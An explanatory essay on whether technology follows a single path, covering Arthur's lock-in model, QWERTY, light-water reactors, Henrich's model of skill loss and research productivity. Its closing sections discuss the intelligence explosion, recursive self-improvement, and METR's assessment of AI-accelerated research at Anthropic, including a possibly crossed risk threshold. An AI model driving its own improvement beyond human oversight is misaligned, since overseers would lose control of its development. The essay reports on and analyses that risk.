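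Anyone who believes that history is mostly accident has to explain the resemblance, but a list of differences would be just as easy to write. The Spanish had iron tools, guns, ploughs, an alphabet and ships that could cross an ocean, all of which the Aztecs lacked. The Aztecs fed a large city partly from plots they built up in shallow lakes, and Spain had no such plots. To measure convergence, someone would have to decide in advance which inventions to check, then count both the similarities and the differences. The comparison with eyes has the same weakness. An octopus's light-sensitive cells face the incoming light, a vertebrate's face away from it, and insects see well enough with a completely different kind of eye.

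Drago adds that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed a state or a complex bureaucracy, and that people there found other ways to coordinate. A determinist can answer that states now cover nearly all the world's land. Drago replies that the spread of an invention is different from inventing it independently. Carts are common in Mexico today because the Spanish brought them, so their presence does not show that the Aztecs would have built them if left alone.

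He also calls the thesis unfalsifiable, though that depends largely on how long a delay it allows. Barnett and colleagues write that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist. Their example is the language model GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, about two years after enough computing power became available. This version of the thesis can be tested, and it fails in some cases. In the magazine Asterisk, Étienne Fortier-Dubois, who is building a timeline of all major inventions, gives the example of the hourglass. Hourglasses require blown glass, which craftsmen in the Middle East developed about 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of one is an Italian painting of 1338, a few decades after the first mechanical clocks in Europe. If the determinist replies that the hourglass did eventually appear, the thesis allows any delay, and no missing invention could count against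 it.

### The wheel at three levels of description

Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the things that distant civilisations developed independently, while Drago uses it as the main counterexample. Both can be right, because they describe the invention at different levels of detail.

| Description | Eurasia | Mesoamerica | Andes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to carry goods overland | Carts, pack animals, porters | Porters | Llamas, porters |
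| A wheel that turns with or on an axle | Yes | Yes, on small figures | None known |
| A wheeled vehicle for loads | Yes | No | No |

At the broadest level, all three regions converge, but this is trivial, since any society that trades has to move its goods somehow. At the middle level, Mesoamericans and Eurasians both invented the wheel, but as far as anyone knows, Andeans did not. At the narrowest level, Eurasia is alone. A writer can therefore show convergence with a broad description or divergence with a narrow one, but the choice is honest only if the description fits the conclusion. Barnett and colleagues want to conclude that the future holds machines that replace workers, not merely machines that help them. That conclusion is narrow, so the broad convergence of ancient societies cannot support it.

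The usual explanation for the missing carts is that nobody had an animal to pull them. Macmillan's *Trade and Technology*, part of a world history textbook, notes that Mesoamerica had no large animals like horses or oxen to domesticate. Drago finds this inadequate because people can push a handcart or a wheelbarrow, and because the Incas had llamas, which they loaded but never harnessed. The explanation is better than he allows, since llamas are small and Inca roads climbed steep slopes by flights of steps. The wheelbarrow became common in Europe only around the thirteenth century, thousands of years after the cart, so it can hardly have been an obvious idea.

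If animals and terrain do explain the difference, the determinist can say that the Aztecs also took the most efficient course available to them. This keeps the link between problems and solutions but gives up a single order for everyone, because societies with different animals, land and materials would have different efficient paths. Most of the inventions that interest Barnett and colleagues belong to a world economy in which firms can buy the same materials nearly anywhere. The concession may therefore do little to weaken their case today, but it means they can no longer use the Aztecs as evidence.

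### Which societies count as evidence

A determinist might also dismiss such cases by arguing that the societies they come from were not really technological. Matthijs Maas, who works on AI governance, examines this reply in *No True Scotland* and rejects five tests that people use to decide which societies count as technological.

One test of a civilisation is whether it had monuments, roads and standing armies. But if these things define a civilisation, it is true by definition that all civilisations developed them. This objection applies to the comparison of Aztecs and Spaniards, since people tend to call the Aztecs a civilisation because of their pyramids and cities. Another test is whether a society left lasting art, which favours people who built in stone. In the second century the Kushans built wooden towers hundreds of feet high near modern Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned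 them down. A test of how well a society treated its people would exclude many empires whose techniques clearly mattered, and a test of resilience would exclude the advanced states that fell to rivals with simpler tools.

The test that Maas takes most seriously counts only technology that led towards the Industrial Revolution. He objects that historians disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution. If the cause was cheap coal, then geography and mining were decisive. If it was the spread of ideas among inventors, the important branch was the one that led to the printing press. Until historians settle this, nobody can say which earlier choices were dead ends. Maas would therefore count all complex societies as evidence and then debate how informative each one is.

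He is right that a rule for excluding cases should not depend on how the cases turned out. Heilbroner's restriction to capitalism mostly meets this standard, because it is based on a cause, competition for profit, that one can look for without knowing what a society invented. It is still reasonable to give ancient Mexico less weight than modern Germany when studying how rival companies behave. The historian Peter Perdue replied to Heilbroner that farming societies also changed, and Maas adds that slower change can make it easier to see the effects of a single invention.

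Industrial societies have also diverged. *technological inevitability* (2008) draws on Thomas Hughes's history of electric power, in which England, France and the United States all electrified, but local politics led them to build substantially different power stations and networks, even though all three had market economies and were subject to the same physical laws.

### What dependency proves

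Fortier-Dubois's timeline in Asterisk has over 1,550 technologies and more than 1,700 connections. He describes its structure as a directed acyclic graph. Every link runs from an earlier invention to a later one, and no chain of links leads back to its start. Such a graph restricts the order of inventions but doesn't fully determine it.

Prerequisites reduce the number of orders in which inventions can arrive, but they leave only one order if they form a single unbroken chain. Suppose that glassmaking has to come before lenses and lenses before the refracting telescope, and that the battery has to come before the electromagnet and the electromagnet before the electromagnetic telegraph. Without these constraints, the six inventions could arrive in 720 different orders (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). With them, 20 orders remain, because the steps of one chain can fall anywhere among the steps of the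 other. Two separate chains of ten inventions each would leave 184,756 orders. Real technologies have more links between them, which reduces the number further.

Many links on a historical tree of inventions record influences rather than requirements. Fortier-Dubois traces the movie camera back to the revolver. The astronomer Pierre Janssen borrowed the turning mechanism of Samuel Colt's handgun for a camera that photographed Venus crossing the sun in 1874. Étienne-Jules Marey adapted it into a "photographic gun", which probably inspired Edison's laboratory. But a world without revolvers could still have had films. A tree of influences always makes the order of inventions look more fixed than it had to be, because it shows only the route people took to each one.

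Dependency therefore rules out some orders of invention. To conclude that there is only one possible order, Barnett and colleagues also need economic incentives to lead to the same one of the remaining orders every time. Incentives may well do that for some inventions, but they depend on prices, laws and the rewards on offer, as the history of interchangeable parts in France, England and America shows.

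## Path dependence and lock-in

The same incentives can lead to different technologies, because people often want a technology more once others use it. *Path Dependence*, an article in an encyclopedia of economic history, gives the example of track gauge, which is more valuable to a railway when more of its connecting lines use the same one. Small, sometimes accidental, early events can then settle which of several workable designs wins. Economists call this dependence of an outcome on early events path dependence. It may end in lock-in, where one technology's lead makes switching to a rival unattractive to each adopter.

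### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the idea its standard mathematical form in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Arthur recalls in *Increasing Returns* that four leading journals had rejected the work over six years.

In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. People arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out, and each takes whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment. Suppose half value A at 10 and B at 3, the other half value B at 10 and A at 3, and the two types arrive in random order. Each adoption of a technology raises its value by 2 for everyone.

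At first people follow their tastes. If A has three more users than B, those users add 6 to A's value, so a person who prefers B compares 9 for A with 10 for B and still takes B. If A has four more users, the comparison is 11 to 10, and even this person takes A. People who prefer A would take it anyway, so from then on everyone takes A and its lead can only grow.

One technology is certain to get four ahead eventually. Until then, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower its lead by one. Whatever the score, four arrivals in a row of the type that prefers the leader are enough to put it four ahead, and the chance of that is 1 in 16. The chance that neither technology has got four ahead after 400 arrivals is therefore less than (15/16)¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 600, and it keeps shrinking towards zero with further arrivals.

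Lock-in takes 16 adoptions on average from a tie, or 16 − *d*² more if one technology already leads by *d*. The next adoption changes the lead to *d* + 1 or *d* − 1 with equal probability. The average of 16 − (*d* + 1)² and 16 − (*d* − 1)² is 15 − *d*², and adding the next adoption gives 16 − *d*². *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* applies the mathematics of the gambler's problem to find the leader's chance of winning.

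| Lead | Leader's chance of winning | Average adoptions until lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 |
| 1 | 62.5% | 15 |
| 2 | 75% | 12 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 7 |
| 4 | 100% | 0 |

The first person to arrive raises one technology's chance of taking the whole market from 50 to 62.5 per cent by happening to need a new machine that day. Someone who knew everybody's tastes could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one.

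This result depends on a technology becoming more attractive as more people use it. In an earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) contrasts this with hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. When technologies become less attractive with use, people turn to whichever one is behind, the two share the market, and early accidents average out. Both can also survive if extra users eventually stop adding any benefit.

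The model contradicts the claim that development must follow a single path, but nobody in it decides which technology should win. Once A is 50 users ahead, each adopter is still free to choose but cannot change the result. A government would then have to pay more than 93 (3 + 100 − 10) to get someone who prefers B to choose it. Near the start, a tiny payment could have decided the contest.

### Settling on the worse technology

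In that example neither technology is better overall. Arthur also showed that people with identical tastes can settle on the worse of two options. Suppose A is worth 10 plus 1 for each earlier adopter, and B is worth 4 plus 3 for each earlier adopter. The first person chooses A, by 10 to 4. The second chooses it by 11 to 4 and the third by 12 to 4, so nobody ever chooses B. Yet if everyone had chosen B, the fifth person would have received 16 instead of 14, and the hundredth 301 instead of 109.

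Chance plays no part in this example, so rerunning it would produce A every time. The example shows that sensible individual choices can add up to a poor result, but not that history could have gone another way. That conclusion depends on the random arrivals in the first example.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that such mistakes last long in real markets. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they point out that the owner of the better technology can pay people to adopt it early. With the numbers above, B's owner would have to pay the first adopter a little over 6 and the second a little over 3. The third would then be indifferent between the two technologies, so a token payment would be enough, and everyone after that would choose B without being paid. Payments totaling about 9 would leave a hundred adopters collectively 9,300 better off, and the owner could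 charge them for part of that gain.

The argument works if somebody owns B and knows how good it will become. Arthur assumed that nobody owned either technology, and people can seldom tell how far an undeveloped one will improve. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that if nobody could have known how good B would become, passing it over was not an avoidable mistake. They accept that early choices often have lasting effects and that people sometimes regret those choices in hindsight. They reject only the claim that markets commonly stay with a technology people know is worse when switching would be worthwhile.

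Much of the dispute over lock-in is about the waste of settling on an inferior design. This matters a good deal to economists but less to the claim that technology must follow a single path. If chance decides between two equally good designs, nobody has lost anything, but technology could still have followed either path.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars carrying the letters tended to jam when a typist struck them in quick succession, and Sholes spent six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce the jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 and finished the layout, putting all the letters of TYPE WRITER in one row so that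 salesmen could type the product's name quickly.

At the start of the 1880s, Americans had only about 5,000 typewriters. Rival makers soon sold machines without bars that could jam, and some used a layout whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. But when touch typing arrived late in that decade, its teachers taught it on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Employers bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout they would find at work. Because manufacturers could change their keys cheaply but typists could not easily relearn their skill, the main rival makers began to offer QWERTY as well between 1895 and 1905.

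David concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". He pointed to the keyboard layout that August Dvorak and William Dealey patented in 1932. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that typists who switched to it repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis answered that they could find virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a page hosted by MIT, describes the Navy's experiments as biased at best. In the 1950s Earle Strong ran a properly controlled test for the US government. A 1956 New York Times article, quoted in His Story Is Bunk's *Consider, from the post-WWII New York Times* (2014), reported that typists on the new keyboard were less accurate and gained less speed than those on the old one. According to *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins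 and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011), other studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's layout 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent ahead. An advantage that small might not justify weeks of retraining.

Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case about speed, but the keyboard is still a good example of path dependence. If several layouts work about equally well, efficiency cannot explain why nearly everyone in the English-speaking world uses QWERTY. *Separating Myth from Probability* finds that QWERTY was about as good a solution to the jamming as anyone could have expected in 1873, so its adoption was not purely an accident. People chose it for a sensible reason and kept it after that reason had gone. Arthur thought this was the most common kind of lock-in, and gave the small wagons of British railways and the programming language FORTRAN as other examples.

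### Light-water reactors

Choosing an inferior design can do much more harm with nuclear reactors than with typewriter keyboards. Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan argued that this design dominates largely because it was adopted early and heavily developed, even though engineers considered it inferior to others.

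The US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines and chose light water around 1950. America's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport in 1957, grew out of the naval programme. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water stations at fixed prices and took heavy losses to build a market. Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of a better technology to subsidise early adopters in this way, but these subsidies supported the design with the richest backers, whether or not it was the best.

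Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* reports that in the 1950s gas-cooled reactors, which Britain and France were building, seemed likely to dominate. France gave them up for light water reactors in 1969.

It is harder to show that light water was inferior, as Cowan claims, than to show that it had an early lead. Nobody developed the alternatives as intensively, so nobody knows how good they would have become. Britain built a second generation of gas-cooled reactors and struggled with it. Dungeness B, begun in 1965, first produced electricity in 1983. That counts against the gas-cooled design, but Britain's programme was also small, which gave it fewer chances to learn from mistakes. Lock-in was not complete, since Canada still gets its nuclear power from heavy-water reactors.

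In Arthur's model, adopters arrive at random and each has little influence, but a few admirals, ministers and company directors chose the reactors. Because they could have chosen differently, the reactor case is stronger evidence against inevitability than the keyboard is.

### The bicycle

The adopters in Arthur's model may prefer different machines, but each can put a value on both. In a 1984 article, the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, whose users disagreed about what it was for. Its pedals were fixed to the front wheel, so a bigger wheel carried the rider further with each turn. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and hard to ride. Many women and older men saw it as dangerous, since a sudden stop could throw the rider over the handlebars.

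Pinch and Bijker argued that the social groups involved with a technology decide together which problems its design has to solve. John Dunlop introduced the air-filled tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists, who did not mind being shaken, laughed at it until riders using it began to win. On this account, the low-wheeled "safety" bicycle took about nineteen years, from 1879 to 1898, to become the settled design because the groups needed that long to agree on what a good bicycle was.

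The historian Nick Clayton objected in 2002 that Pinch and Bijker had relied on poor secondary sources and got parts of the story wrong. A plainer explanation for the result is that a chain and gears let a small wheel turn several times for each turn of the pedals, so the high wheel was no longer needed once manufacturers could make good chains cheaply. Cyclists worldwide then adopted much the same machine. The case therefore shows that users influenced the pace of change and the designs makers tried, but it gives little reason to think that people might still be riding high-wheelers today.

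A later episode is better evidence of branching. In 1933 Francis Faure, a second-tier French professional cyclist, broke the record for distance ridden in an hour on a recumbent bicycle, which reduces air resistance by having the rider lie back. In 1934 the international cycling federation responded by defining a racing bicycle in a way that excluded recumbents. Recumbents have remained uncommon ever since, though their cost and awkwardness in traffic are probably also part of the reason.

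### A small rerun of history

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts found a way to run the same small market several times, which nobody can do with the markets of the 1880s. In their 2006 study, 14,341 people, most of them young, visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download the ones they liked. The researchers randomly assigned some visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the songs and bands. They divided the others among eight "worlds", where visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

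Song rankings differed between the worlds. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came 26th in the independent group, first in one of the eight worlds and 40th in another. A song in the independent group's top five had only about a 50 per cent chance of reaching the top five in a given world. Popular songs were also further ahead of the rest in the worlds than in the independent group. Both effects were larger in a second version of the experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across the page.

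Quality still mattered, because the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. In a follow-up published in 2008, Salganik and Watts showed some new visitors a false ranking that put the least popular songs at the top. Many songs stayed as popular or obscure as the false ranking had made them, but the very best gradually climbed back.

The experiment is unusually clean evidence that small early differences can decide which of several decent options succeeds. It is less informative about machines, because a failed bridge does harm that a bad song does not, and engineers can measure performance in a way that listeners cannot. The researchers also supplied all 48 songs in advance, so the experiment repeated people's choices but not the writing of the songs. Technology could take a different path at either stage, invention or adoption.

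### How much of technology could have been different

Clancy's *Are Technologies Inevitable?* covers both stages. It starts from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's idea of "replaying life's tape", in which evolution begins again from some point in the past and reaches an entirely different result. Inventors mostly combine things that already exist, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. A hundred components can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. People have tried only a fraction of the possibilities, and rather haphazardly.

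Clancy counters that the number of possible technologies may not matter if only a few are useful. Biology may work like this: octopuses and vertebrates, for example, evolved similar eyes independently. People can also discover the same regularities in nature by many routes, and inventors, unlike evolution, can look ahead and skip unpromising combinations. For these reasons, Clancy expects that the major kinds of technology would appear anyway.

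The keyboard illustrates both arguments. Forty keys can be arranged in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways, so nobody would expect another history to produce exactly QWERTY. But a great many of those layouts would be good to type on, and nearly any history with typewriters would have ended with one of them. The question for any technology is whether its possible paths differ in ways people would care about.

### The hardware lottery

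In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that AI research had branched in this way. An idea wins what she called the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available computers and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network, a program that learns from data by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections. Researchers had worked out the main training method by the 1980s, but ordinary processors, which do calculations largely one after another, ran large networks too slowly. Graphics chips, designed for video games, do thousands of simple calculations at once. In 2012 a Google team trained a network with a billion connections on 16,000 processor cores. A year later, another group trained a network of that size on three machines with graphics chips. Within a few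 years much of AI research had shifted to neural networks, after decades in which most of the field had worked on other methods.

The historical account of the delay is convincing. It fits the idea of a tech tree, since neural networks seem to have needed fast parallel chips as the steam engine needed accurate cylinders. Hooker's stronger suggestion is that other ideas may have lost because they lacked suitable hardware. This is hard to test, because the success of neural networks shows that they work extremely well, but not how well a rival would have worked after the same investment. For the same reason, nobody knows how good gas-cooled reactors might have become.

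Hooker also expected chips to become more specialised, making it more expensive to pursue ideas that did not suit them. That has largely happened. The transformer, a neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 partly because it made good use of parallel chips, became the basis of nearly all large language models. In 2022 the chipmaker Nvidia released a processor with a component called the Transformer Engine, and in 2024 the start-up Etched announced a chip that would run only transformers.

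Researchers have more freedom to change the transformer than the hardware it runs on, because a new program costs far less to try than a new kind of chip. In 2025 the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot released models in which about three-quarters of the layers keep a running summary of the text, which takes less computation than the transformer's usual comparison of every word with every other. Their designers still had to make the new layers run fast on graphics chips.

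### How lock-in ends

*QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* explains that lock-in to an old technology lasts unless the present value of the gain from switching exceeds the cost of the switch. A much better rival technology can therefore overcome a large lead.

People often cite home video for the opposite conclusion. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before RCA began selling machines that used the rival VHS format in 1977. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, the two formats were technically very similar, but the larger VHS cassette held more tape, and buyers wanted to record whole films and football games. VHS was outselling Betamax within months. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes laboratory experiments in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan likewise found no case of people staying with an inferior product over time.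 However, switching products is easier in a laboratory, where players have no factories to rebuild and little to relearn.

In *Unlocking Technology*, Spulber also considers lock-in unlikely, and mentions the European Commission's case against Microsoft over its media player. The Commission feared in 2004 that Microsoft would dominate that market, but Adobe's Flash Player and Apple's iTunes soon overtook Microsoft's player.

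People can also switch together. In 1886 the railways of the American South moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track over about two days, so that their trains could run on northern lines. A company would have gained little by doing this alone.

A better rival to a locked-in technology can take a century to appear. Electric, steam and petrol cars all sold well in the United States in 1900, but petrol cars then took over the market. In 2024, more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric. Their batteries had improved, partly because people wanted phones and laptops, and governments had paid large subsidies, which in Arthur's model can succeed where small ones fail. By then, petrol cars had affected where people lived and what they breathed for about a century, so lock-in can matter a great deal even if it ends.

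Many branches make hardly any difference to what a technology does. Trains in India and Spain run on wider tracks than trains in France and carry passengers just as well. Barnett and colleagues could accept every such case and still expect machines to replace workers, whatever chips those machines run on. They would have more trouble with branches that affect people's lives. Arthur suggests that small events may decide whether road or rail comes to dominate a country's freight, and the same may be true of passengers. Cars and trains both get people to work, but a fifteen-year-old or someone with failing eyesight can travel alone in a city built around trains and often cannot in one built around cars.

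## Loss, slowdown and acceleration

The continuation claim is compatible with any amount of branching, but it would be false if people forgot techniques as fast as they invented them, or if new ideas became too hard to find. Some writers instead expect machines that can improve themselves to make development much faster soon.

### How a small population can lose skills

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived on the island and used only around two dozen kinds of tool. Aboriginal groups on the mainland had these and many more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and sewn cloaks. The Tasmanians had once made bone tools and eaten fish, but had given up both by about 3,000 years ago.

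In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich offered a mathematical explanation. Suppose that everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. The typical learner falls short by an amount *a*, the copying loss. But results vary, with a spread of *b*, and a lucky or inventive learner may do better than the teacher. The more learners there are, the further ahead the best of them is likely to be. Under the distribution Henrich chose, the best of *N* learners is on average *b*(ln *N* + 0.577) above the typical one, where ln is the natural logarithm. That person becomes the next teacher, so in each generation skill changes by:

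−*a* + *b*(ln *N* + 0.577)

Skill holds steady when this is zero, so ln *N* = *a*/*b* − 0.577. If the copying loss is seven times the spread, ln *N* is 6.423 and the critical population is about 616 learners. With twice as many learners, skill rises by 0.69*b* per generation, and with half as many it falls by the same amount. An easier skill, with a ratio of 5, needs about 83 learners, while a harder one, with a ratio of 9, needs about 4,550, slightly more than the population of Tasmania. A group that loses contact with its neighbours should therefore keep its simple techniques and gradually lose the most difficult ones, without anyone becoming less intelligent.

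The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools may have been adequate. He argued that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on the environment than on population, because people need more elaborate equipment where a failed hunt could mean starvation. Henrich's best answer is that the mainlanders across the strait lived in a similar climate but had far more tools.

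In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and three colleagues argued that Henrich's model links population to skill only under implausible conditions. Henrich assumed, for example, that everyone copies the best craftsman on the island, but children in small societies often learn crafts from their parents. Vaesen and his colleagues also found that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence conflicts with the model's predictions. Tasmania is a difficult test of the model because wooden tools and nets, unlike bone points, usually rot, so nobody can be sure that the islanders ever had most of the things they are supposed to have lost. The islanders may also have stopped making bone points because they needed less sewn clothing once the ice age ended.

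Henrich's general idea has some support elsewhere. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten island societies in the Pacific and counted 13 kinds of fishing tool on Malekula, which had about 1,100 people, and 71 in Hawaii, which had about 275,000. The link between population and tool variety is loose, since the Trobriand Islands had 8,000 people and only 19 kinds. Population and contact probably affect how much knowledge a society can retain, but the Tasmanian case alone does not establish that they do.

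### Techniques lost and regained

Henrich's mechanism can still apply in a world of eight billion people who can write things down, because the population that matters is the number of people who practise a particular skill, and that can be very small. The United States made a classified material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, until 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, most of the people who knew the process had left and the records were incomplete. Engineers followed the old method as well as they could, but the product did not work. After several years and tens of millions of dollars, they discovered the original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients. Nobody had known it mattered, and modern purification was removing it.

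Older losses lasted much longer, but people regained those abilities too, often by different methods. Divers found the Antikythera mechanism, the geared Greek computer that Drago mentions, in a shipwreck in 1901, long after European clockmakers had developed complex gearing without it. Portland cement, which Joseph Aspdin patented in 1824, also differs from the ancient Roman recipe. Such cases are consistent with the continuation claim if it is about humanity over thousands of years, but they are evidence against promises of steady growth in a particular country or century.

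### The rising cost of new ideas

Development could also slow down even if no knowledge were lost. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity, which they define as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker.

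Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 per cent a year from the early 1970s to 2014, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by nearly 7 per cent a year. They also found declines in farming and medicine, and calculated that research effort across the American economy has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

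This result depends on measuring growth in percentages. Intel's first processor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, so doubling the number meant adding 2,300 more. By 2014, doubling it on a large chip meant adding billions. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity had soared. Percentages are the better measure if each doubling brings roughly the same benefit, which is how economists usually treat income. One technology can also run out of easy improvements while researchers move on to another, as they moved from steam to electricity. The continuation claim therefore depends more on the estimate for the whole economy than on the one for chips.

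### When growth lasts, fades or accelerates

Economists describe these possibilities with a short equation, in which *A* is the stock of knowledge and *R* is research effort:

growth rate of *A* = *R* × *A*^(−β)

The number β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0, ideas do not get harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of knowledge halves the growth that a given effort produces. For chips, research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year while the technology grew by 35 per cent a year, which gives a β of about 0.2 (6.8 ÷ 35). Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is about 3 for the American economy.

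Growing research effort can sustain the growth of knowledge indefinitely. Suppose β is 2 and research effort grows by 4 per cent a year. Knowledge can then grow by 2 per cent a year, because that growth makes ideas about 4 per cent harder to find each year and the extra effort offsets this. If effort stays constant, knowledge still increases, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

As long as people do the research, research effort can keep growing only if the population does, because the share of people who work as researchers cannot exceed 100 per cent. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones considers what happens if the population shrinks. If a group of 1,000 researchers shrinks by 1 per cent a year, it will supply only about 100,000 more years of work in total (1,000 ÷ 0.01). Knowledge then approaches a ceiling while the population dwindles away. This is a real possibility, since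 the United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s, but Jones's result requires birth rates to stay low for centuries and machines never to replace human researchers.

If machines replace human researchers, research effort may rise in proportion to knowledge, because better technology means more researchers or more capable ones. The result depends on whether β is above or below 1. In this table, growth always starts at 2 per cent a year.

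| Research effort | β | Growth once knowledge has doubled | Growth once it has quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 1.4% | 1% |
| Constant | 2 | 0.5% | 0.125% |
| In proportion to knowledge | 0.5 | 2.8% | 4% |
| In proportion to knowledge | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| In proportion to knowledge | 2 | 1% | 0.5% |

If effort grows in proportion to knowledge and β is 0.5, knowledge takes 50 years to quadruple, 25 years to quadruple again and 12.5 years to quadruple a third time. The equation reaches infinity after 100 years, so it must stop describing anything real before then. If β is 2, growth slows even with many improving machines.

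The estimates of 0.2 and 3 are on opposite sides of this line, but they do not settle much because one measures knowledge by the number of transistors on a chip and the other by the productivity of an economy. A thousandfold rise in the first might go with a much smaller rise in the second. Anyone who predicts an explosion has to say what is growing and show that the effort behind it grows fast enough in the same units.

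### The intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic case for acceleration in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine than itself. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio 2026). People now call the process recursive self-improvement.

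Good had a reason to expect research effort to rise with knowledge, but he gave none for thinking that β would be below 1. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, makes this objection by comparing machine design to chess, where extra computing power brings diminishing returns. If a machine's rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, a machine with an intelligence of 1,000 units would improve only about ten times as fast as one with 2 units. Its intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly.

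The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called the explosion the Singularity. He predicted that it would happen between 2005 and 2030, as Noah Smith (2026) recalls in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* Vinge followed Good's reasoning, while Kurzweil relies more on the historical record. Kurzweil argues that each generation of technology helps to build the next, and that when one kind of computing reaches its limit, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. But Bloom and colleagues' figures suggest that an 18-fold increase in researchers sustained the steady improvement of recent decades, which makes it an example of growing human effort rather than of technology accelerating by itself.

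Machines also need time to improve one another. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if this time rapidly approaches zero. If building and testing a new model always took at least a month, progress could still be faster than exponential, but it would not approach infinity at a fixed date. The minimum generation time depends on what the loop includes. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three loops: one in which AI improves only software, one in which it also improves chips, and one that includes the whole industrial base. Software can change within hours, but a chip factory takes years to build.

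### METR's measurements at Anthropic

Until recently this debate had little direct evidence of how AI affects AI research. In November 2026 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of Anthropic based on eleven weeks of access to internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

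The estimate comes mainly from an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. However, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

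Outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind that 80 per cent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help competitors. METR does not accept payment for such work (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), but it depends on companies for access. METR nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finding it plausible that models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

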